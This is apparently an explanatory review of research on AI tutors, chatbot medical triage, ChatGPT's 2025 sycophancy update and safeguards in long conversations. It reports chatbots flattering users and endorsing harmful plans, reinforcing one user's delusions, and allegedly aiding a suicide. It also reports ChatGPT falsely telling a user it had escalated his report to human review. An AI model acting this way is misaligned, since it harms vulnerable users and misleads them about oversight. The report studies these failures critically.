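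Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, doubts that the assistant could have done so much damage. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode on. If all the harm fell on the students who used the assistant, and use was similar in the same-course sections, users' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15). That would move an average student to roughly the bottom 1% of the class, which is hard to believe after one or two sessions with a chatbot.

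Something else probably contributed. Instructors who had the assistant may have taught differently or relied less on online activities, and with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could shift the average. The trial is a reason to be cautious about simply making such a tool available, but it is weak evidence that using the tool lowers a student's grades.

### Does the rollout explain the different results?

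The three results are consistent with an effect of rollout, in which students gain when teachers build the tutor into lessons and gain little or lose when its use is left to them. But they don't isolate that effect, because the trials differed in almost everything else. They tested different products (Google's tool, Khanmigo and the Maryland assistant). The students were secondary pupils in Sierra Leone, American pupils who were behind in mathematics, and undergraduates in many subjects. The school trials measured outcomes with mathematics tests, while the Maryland trial used course grades, which instructors award.

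Comparing pupils in the same school who use an AI tutor more with those who use it less doesn't isolate the tutor's effect. Barshay describes a study of about 6,000 pupils in Arizona, where those who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor called Goblins scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The more frequent users may have been more motivated and might have scored higher than the others even without it.

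*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) gives some evidence that instructors' involvement matters. In classes where instructors designed their own uses of AI, learning rose by 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly by supervised paper exams. This result contrasts sharply with Maryland's, but the software and the way of measuring learning also differed, so the instructors' role may not fully explain the contrast.

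A better test would keep the software the same and vary only how people use it. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a small test of this kind with 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some had unrestricted access to an AI tutor, while others had to read on their own before they could open it, and the two groups' results differed. The comparison isolates the effect of one access rule, but it doesn't test the effect of a teacher's training or encouragement.

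The closest test of a whole rollout used Khan Academy rather than an AI tutor. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. All the schools had Khan Academy, but they received different amounts of help putting it into practice, and the researchers attribute large learning gains to the extra support. Penda could run a similar experiment by giving every clinician the same version of AI Consult and coaching only half of them.

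## Members of the public using chatbots to judge medical symptoms

Penda's clinicians had medical training and colleagues who coached them in using AI Consult, but people who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms usually have neither. They decide which details to mention, interpret the reply on their own, and then choose whether to stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), which describes a test of chatbots that advise patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A study of more than 500,000 health-related conversations with Microsoft Copilot found that nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions.

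### How the Oxford trial worked

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, run from August to October 2024. Each participant read a description of a patient, imagined being that patient at home, and decided what to do.

In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Others involved gallstones, pneumonia and the common cold. The descriptions included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered, as they would with a real illness.

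The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, and did not know which model they had. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Most participants completed two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

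Participants chose the service they needed from a five-step scale: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency (A&E), or an ambulance. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best answer to each. Participants also named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario. A participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' combined list. The scoring allowed for misspellings and did not penalise wrong guesses.

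The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly, with no participant involved.

### Where the right answer was lost

When tested alone, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. When participants used it, it mentioned one in 65.7% of conversations. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, whichever of the three models they used.

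Out of 100 cases, GPT-4o could identify a relevant condition in about 95 when given the full text, but mentioned one in only about 66 when talking with people. In at least 31 of those 66 conversations, the participant's final answer included no relevant condition. The two losses are about the same size, so fixing only one would still leave a large gap between the model's results alone and its results with users. Of the steps set out at the start, most of the failures occurred in what information reached the model and what users took from its replies.

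The other two models also scored lower in conversation than alone. Llama 3 fell from 99.2% to 67.0%, and Command R+ fell from 90.8% to 73.2%. Command R+ had the lowest score alone and the highest in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversation scores overlap. A buyer would therefore have learned little from the solo scores about which model would serve the public best.

### Naming a condition and choosing what to do

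The control group named a relevant condition more often than the chatbot users did. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports rates of more than 40% for people using search tools and about 35% for chatbot users. The controls were also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions on the doctors' lists.

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right service, but with 600 responses in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Overall, participants chose the right service in about 43% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

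The models were less accurate on this question even when tested without users. GPT-4o chose the right service in 64.7% of cases, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%.

For a patient's health, choosing the right service usually matters more than naming the condition. Someone with bleeding around the brain doesn't need to know the medical term if they go straight to A&E. On choice of service, the trial found no benefit from using a chatbot and no sign that chatbot users chose worse than people with a search engine. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side, made a stronger claim in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), saying that asking a model about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the conversations support her, but so many people in the control group also chose the wrong service that the chatbots did not measurably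 add to the errors.

Using a chatbot may still have raised people's opinion of it. Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the controls but were more likely to say they would recommend such models to friends or family for medical purposes, which is an early sign of over-reliance.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some information the model needed. In 7 of these 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. In a conversation about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how severe it was or how often it came, all of which could have helped identify the condition.

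Few patients know which details a doctor would want, so doctors ask questions. Bean and colleagues argue that chatbots for patients will need a similar skill.

Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about the student's headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Science News reports that one wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could kill someone with a brain haemorrhage.

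These messages were similar but not medically equivalent, because sudden onset is an important sign of this kind of bleeding. However, the second participant had read the same scenario and could have supplied the missing detail if asked a single question. The example shows an incomplete description as much as an inconsistent model.

Other errors came from the models alone. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In another, it recommended an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number, although all participants lived in the UK. Some participants coped well with mistakes. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms in the kidney-stone scenario, one participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

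Participants also struggled to recognise good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' lists. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. Someone who picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

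Participants had little basis for judging the chatbot's suggestions. Two seemed to judge the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a detail to check the chatbot's suggestions against later. This is a clever test, but it requires the user to know which detail would distinguish one condition from another.

*CARE-Bench* describes a related problem, in which replies that mix self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions can contain sound medical information but still leave readers unsure what to do first. If the patient's description is vague, a few specific questions and a brief safety warning may be better than a long answer that covers every possibility.

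### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Trials with a thousand people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper kinds of test would have predicted the result. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark that draws on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%.

The researchers then compared the exam scores with participants' results for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The exam score was higher in all 30 for naming conditions and in 26 for choosing a service. The two sets of scores were largely unrelated, so developers could not correct for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Some question sets were very small, with only six questions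 on tinnitus, which would weaken any relationship, but the exam scores still did not usefully predict where people would go wrong.

The second test used simulated users, which are AI models that play the part of a person. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no new symptoms. GPT-4o then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model.

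The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right service in 57.3%. Their choices also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one.

Besides being too optimistic, the simulation barely showed which scenarios were hardest for people. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a service, real participants scored only about 2 or 3 points higher, and even that relationship was uncertain. The researchers found no relationship for naming conditions.

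One likely reason is that GPT-4o, which can pass medical exams, still had its medical knowledge after being instructed to have none, so it may have mentioned the important symptoms without being asked. The simulation also used a single model for every patient, while almost a thousand people used the chatbots in the trial, each with their own habits and guesses about what mattered.

Better simulations may narrow the gap. For *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing triage chatbots, teams that run health services in South Africa, Kenya and India helped base the simulated users on the people they serve. Even so, these simulated users may still produce unrealistic results. The Oxford comparison suggests running the same scenarios with real people to see whether the same failures appear.

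### How far the Oxford result applies today

All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The 2024 models could already name a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could not help much there. A model that asked better questions might help a great deal, but only another trial with people could measure whether it did.

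Newer models still make mistakes about urgency when tested without users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models' answers to respiratory questions. In 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These figures don't account for what patients choose to mention or how they interpret the reply.

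Researchers have also begun to study real patients rather than acted scenarios. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a diagnostic chatbot in a primary care clinic, and *SymptomAI* (2026), on an agent for everyday symptom assessment, includes a questionnaire about people's own symptoms. Such studies would also need a comparison group without the chatbot to repeat the Oxford test.

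A second reason for caution about the Oxford result is that the participants were acting out scenarios. They were not in pain or afraid, and each received £2.25. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover and may try harder to describe the pain, but fear may make people explain themselves badly. The control group was acting too, so the artificial setting does not by itself explain why chatbot users were worse at naming conditions.

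The trial favored the chatbots in one respect, because it left out a kind of failure that members of the public can face. When a technical fault stopped some of the chatbots from responding, the researchers replaced the 98 participants affected.

The comparison between the models alone and the people using them is uneven. Each model alone received the whole case as doctors had written it, with a direct request to name the relevant conditions. A participant might give the model only a few of the symptoms and ask only whether to see a doctor. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap, because the test of a model alone begins after someone has already organized the patient's problem. The scoring may also have helped the models, since a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a right one.

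For these reasons, 94.7% is better understood as an upper limit than as a level GPT-4o could have reached with ordinary users. The objection does not weaken the comparison with the control group, who read the same scenarios and were scored the same way. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first, corrects a patient's unsafe plan and leaves a clear record for a clinician who takes over.

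### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service within ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested how well it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Like the Oxford tests of models alone, this test involved no patients.

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient reported a remark such as a friend's reassurance. These variations produced 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department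 immediately.

The chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians who set the correct answers. It also recommended a doctor's visit in 64.8% of cases where the patient could have stayed at home. It was much more accurate at the intermediate levels of urgency, with correct recommendations in 93.0% of level B cases and 76.9% of level C cases.

The 51.6% under-triage rate is based on only 64 responses about two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of them, including 28 about one asthma scenario in which the patient was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. The other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery, it under-triaged none. Including these would reduce the rate to about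 17% (33 of 192), so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

The asthma result is still a concern. ChatGPT Health described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but concluded that it did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that no experienced clinician would have delayed treatment.

They also found that reassurance or alarm from friends and family could change the advice in cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable. When the patient reported such a remark, 13.3% of recommendations differed from the usual one, compared with 3.3% when the patient did not. The reported odds ratio of 11.7 sounds more alarming than the consequences. Of the 32 recommendations that changed after a remark, 30 stayed within the acceptable range. Only 21 of the 40 that changed, with or without a remark,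 became less urgent.

ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line, but it did so in only 4 of the 14 versions of the scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and in none when it also included normal test results. Normal blood tests do not make a suicidal person safer, so this looks like a real fault, and the finding does not depend on how anyone scores the advice.

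### How the format changed the measured failure rate

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used exam-like prompts, with instructions to use only the information in the message and to choose a single letter even if ChatGPT Health would normally ask questions. In the peer review file, a reviewer did not think the prompts represented what a real patient might write, and suggested letting the model answer freely. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a publication for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service.

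Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, easier than real use, because real users give less complete information. The Oxford conversations support this. But the prompt also prevented the chatbot from asking follow-up questions, which in a good conversation would fill in what the first message left out.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of the evaluation format. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they used general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first study, five models judged 17 new scenarios. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with natural, patient-style messages and free answers than with the exam-style prompt.

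The effect was much larger in an asthma case where only the answer format changed. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The exam format therefore caused some models to make an error that did not appear in their ordinary advice.

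An early version of the paper concluded that natural messages improve triage, but the researchers withdrew that general claim because a second study reversed the overall result. The second study tested six models on all 60 of Ramaswamy and colleagues' original cases, in the basic version without remarks or obstacles. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency, and the researchers replaced eight that did not. The table gives the share of answers within the accepted range and the share of emergency answers marked as under-triaged.

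| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Within accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original exam-style prompt | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, the model did slightly worse with patient-style messages than with the original prompt when it could answer freely. It did best with the same messages when it had to reply with one letter. The first study used different scenarios and changed several things at once, including the instructions and, in some messages, the amount of information. Its 6.4-point gain therefore does not show that chatbots are generally safer when people write to them naturally.

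The second study shows how a controlled test can exaggerate failure. Every free-text answer marked as under-triage on the emergency cases advised the patient to seek care the same day. Two AI judges had to convert this advice into one of the four letters, and chose C, "within 24–48 hours", because they were scoring the main recommendation. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, for example, the models being tested typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Recording this advice as C makes it look less safe than it was.

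The test also stopped too soon, because it counted the chatbot's first reply as its final decision. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient could check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. In an ordinary conversation, the patient could reply and the chatbot could revise its advice.

This does not show that ChatGPT Health was safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the product, and they could not fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. When the asthma case included only symptoms, most answers in every format recommended less than emergency care. A physician on the team did not think emergency care was the only defensible answer for that patient and rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe, but this was one person's judgement of a small sample.

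The safety of a conditional plan also depends on the patient. A doctor may see "be seen today, or go now if your ketones are high" as sound advice, but a frightened person without a ketone meter may take it as permission to wait. The Oxford participants often failed to pick out the right suggestion from only two or three. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend longer test conversations in which the patient's answers follow a script, so that the model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice. These tests would show whether the model asks the right questions, but researchers would still need real users to learn whether people understand the final answer and act on it.

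## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and safeguards in long conversations

The triage tests scored only a chatbot's first reply. But some people talk to chatbots for hours a day over weeks or months, often about personal matters. Ordinary use revealed two problems with ChatGPT in 2025. In April, OpenAI released an update that users had liked in testing, but it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In August, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

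The first problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put flattering or agreeing with the user ahead of the truth or the user's interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* traces it to models that pursue human approval above all else.

### How user ratings changed the model

OpenAI published two explanations of the April update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail about the training and testing. Both are OpenAI's accounts of its own mistake, though the second includes some embarrassing facts, such as its testers' doubts.

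GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI regularly updated its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

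The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user approval more weight in training can favor flattery even if OpenAI does not intend it. As an invented example, suppose a user plans to quit a job and put all their savings into a weak business idea. A candid reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.64. If approval counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66.

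Ratings are still useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users rate a reply within moments of reading it, so ratings miss problems that appear later, such as the failure of a business based on the reply, which may take a year.

### The tests that the update passed

OpenAI checked the update with offline evaluations, which are stored sets of prompts that test skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but it did not require updates to pass a sycophancy test before release.

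OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. If users are assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the update. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

This test was more realistic than the medical exam questions that failed to predict the Oxford results, because real users brought their own questions. But thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model, so the test partly measured whether training for approval had produced approval. More users would have made this measurement more precise, but would not have shown whether the advice was good.

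OpenAI's expert testers spend time talking to each new model before release, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the April 2025 update felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these checks. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called the decision "the wrong call".

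### How OpenAI withdrew it

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become too flattering, and some of its replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it wrote. OpenAI said the update could also fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

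By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good, and that it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even small updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

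The company caught this failure within days partly because the flattery was obvious in single replies and a great many people saw it at once. A false belief that grows over weeks in one person's private chat is much harder to spot, especially if that person is happy with the conversation and has no reason to report it.

### Bing's limit on conversation length

Microsoft had found a problem with long conversations two years earlier. In February 2023, it let a limited group try a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a built-in chatbot. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist who spent two hours trying to steer the chatbot back to ordinary search while it declared its love for him. *Bing Unbound* quotes the chatbot as writing, "You're married, but you love me."

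After the new Bing's first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that Bing could become repetitive or stray from its intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The same post reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's answers were positive. An overall figure like this can hide a serious fault in long sessions, because most sessions are short.

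To prevent long sessions, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day in its next post on *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It soon raised the session limit to six turns and added a counter.

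The limit made a two-hour argument with the chatbot impossible within one session, and it barely inconvenienced people using a search engine. It would inconvenience users of a general assistant much more, because someone revising a long document or talking through a bereavement would have to start again every few minutes.

### Why safeguards can weaken

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The company said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer after many more messages.

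Longer conversations would be more likely to contain a harmful reply even if the safeguards stayed equally strong. If each reply had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, a ten-turn test would have about a 1% chance of containing at least one harmful reply, and a 500-turn conversation about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500). To show that safeguards weaken during a conversation, testers have to find that later replies are more likely to be harmful than earlier ones.

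OpenAI has published results from a 40-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, which Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) describe in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

One likely cause is the growing context, all the text the model takes into account when it writes a reply. By the hundredth turn, the user's latest message is a small part of that text, and an early warning sign may be thousands of words back. Morrin and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn.

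The conversation's tone can also reinforce itself, because the context includes the model's own replies. A model that has agreed with a theory forty times is continuing a text in which agreement is the established pattern. Microsoft gave an early version of this explanation when it said that Bing copied its users' tone. The user changes as well. Dohnány and colleagues argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases can strengthen each other in a feedback loop, as the person becomes more isolated.

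Memory across sessions may extend these effects. ChatGPT can carry information from one chat into another, so a new chat isn't always the fresh start that Bing's limit provided. In its account of the April update, OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. But a model without memory has no reason to be cautious when someone who mentioned suicide in an earlier chat asks a seemingly innocent question in a new one.

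### The Allan Brooks transcripts

Allan Brooks, who lives near Toronto, came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a mathematical formula with enormous powers and that the fate of the world depended on him. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says he talked with ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. He had no history of mental illness. According to Fortune (2025), the conversations totaled more than a million words.

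Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told Brooks that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and to contact the US National Security Agency. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts (Adler, 2025), so software could have detected the problem.

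OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update by May. The Brooks case therefore suggests that the update was not the only cause of such conversations, and that restoring an older model was not enough to prevent them.

Google's Gemini, another chatbot, helped Brooks realize that his beliefs were false. It may have been able to help because it hadn't spent three weeks agreeing with him, or because it was a different model. Getting a second opinion from a system that hasn't taken part in the conversation is a plausible safeguard, but one case can't show how often it would work.

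When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" for review. He asked whether this was true, and it said that it had triggered a flag manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. All of this was false. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review and could not see whether any automatic system had flagged the chat.

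This false claim could itself have done harm, because someone who believes they have reported a danger may stop trying to report it. Brooks contacted OpenAI's support team directly and described severe psychological harm. Support first explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him, then sent a general message about errors in ChatGPT's answers. After a third attempt, Brooks still had no sign that anyone had read his report properly.

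A better model would help, but so would simpler fixes. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features, testing whether it describes them honestly, and staffing support teams to handle such reports. Hill and Freedman (2025) reported the case for The New York Times, and an OpenAI spokeswoman told them that the company was working on "getting scenarios like role play right".

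### Deaths and lawsuits

Some people have died after long conversations with ChatGPT. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of use and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him practical help and offered to help write a suicide note. In the same month, a man with earlier diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder provoked police into killing him, after ChatGPT claimed to be a woman killed by OpenAI and encouraged his anger. In August, a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself. He had shared conversations in which ChatGPT appeared to support his belief that she was poisoning and watching him.

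A transcript records what a chatbot wrote, but it isn't enough on its own to establish that the person would have lived without the chatbot, because illness, family circumstances and earlier events may also have contributed to the death.

OpenAI faces lawsuits over mental health and ChatGPT. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) said in February that a court had coordinated several of them into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. Coordination is a procedural step, not a finding that OpenAI caused harm. The company asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Its admission that safeguards can weaken applies to the product in general and doesn't establish what happened in any one case.

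### The audit of 810 conversations

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, Nature Medicine, August 2026) tested chatbots in mental-health conversations that ran over several turns. An AI model played users with one of five kinds of vulnerability: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each simulated user had one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with something risky. The researchers tested all 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations.

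They were looking for replies that would help most people but could make a particular condition worse. An earlier version of the work, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), gives the example of someone with OCD who fears contamination. The chatbot reassures them, they feel better for a while, and so they learn to ask again. The chatbot might get full marks for kindness on a test of a single reply. With a user who is becoming manic, the same problem can start when the chatbot is enthusiastic about a plan that leaves no time for sleep.

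A second AI model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Among the simulated conditions, scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for OCD. Scores were significantly lower when the simulated user was psychologically healthy. They also rose as conversations went on, most steeply with psychosis and mania.

The rise comes partly from the study's design. The researchers instructed the simulated user to provoke a failure, so it could press harder with each turn. Each conversation ended as soon as the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Worse replies would therefore tend to come last even if conversation length had no effect.

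A further experiment gives stronger evidence that a chatbot's earlier replies affect its later ones. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot scored about 0.4 points lower on a 10-point scale than in a matching conversation with the original reply. This improvement is modest, but it came from changing one message and didn't fade significantly during those turns, which suggests that catching the first bad reply is worthwhile.

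Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the model's scores agreed with individual clinicians' scores slightly better than the clinicians' scores agreed with one another (correlations of 0.49 and 0.41). Neither correlation is high, which shows that single replies are hard to judge. The clinicians described 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or realistic. But the simulated patients in the Oxford trial also wrote plausible messages, and they still did much better than real people.

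Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 3.02. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Anthropic's models had played both the user and the judge, so the researchers tested Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in those roles, and its score rose to 1.9. That is still lower than GPT-5's original score, but the two scores came from different judges, so the size of Sonnet's lead is uncertain.

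The results don't show how often people have such conversations. The University of Oxford warns against reading them that way, because the test deliberately put the chatbots under pressure. The researchers also connected to the models directly, without the companies' added filters, instructions and memory, so the products may be safer or less safe than the models tested. Ten turns is also very short compared with Brooks's 300 hours of conversation. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to check short tests against much longer ones and against real transcripts.

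### Emotional dependence

A chatbot can also harm someone without endorsing a false belief. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Every reply may be warm and accurate while the user sleeps less and stops seeing friends.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* describes how this can develop in someone with insecure attachment. The user asks whether the chatbot really cares, it responds with strong reassurance, and the user comes to rely on it more and needs to ask again. In the audit, concerning behaviour rose earlier and more sharply when simulated users wanted this kind of closeness than when they had most other aims.

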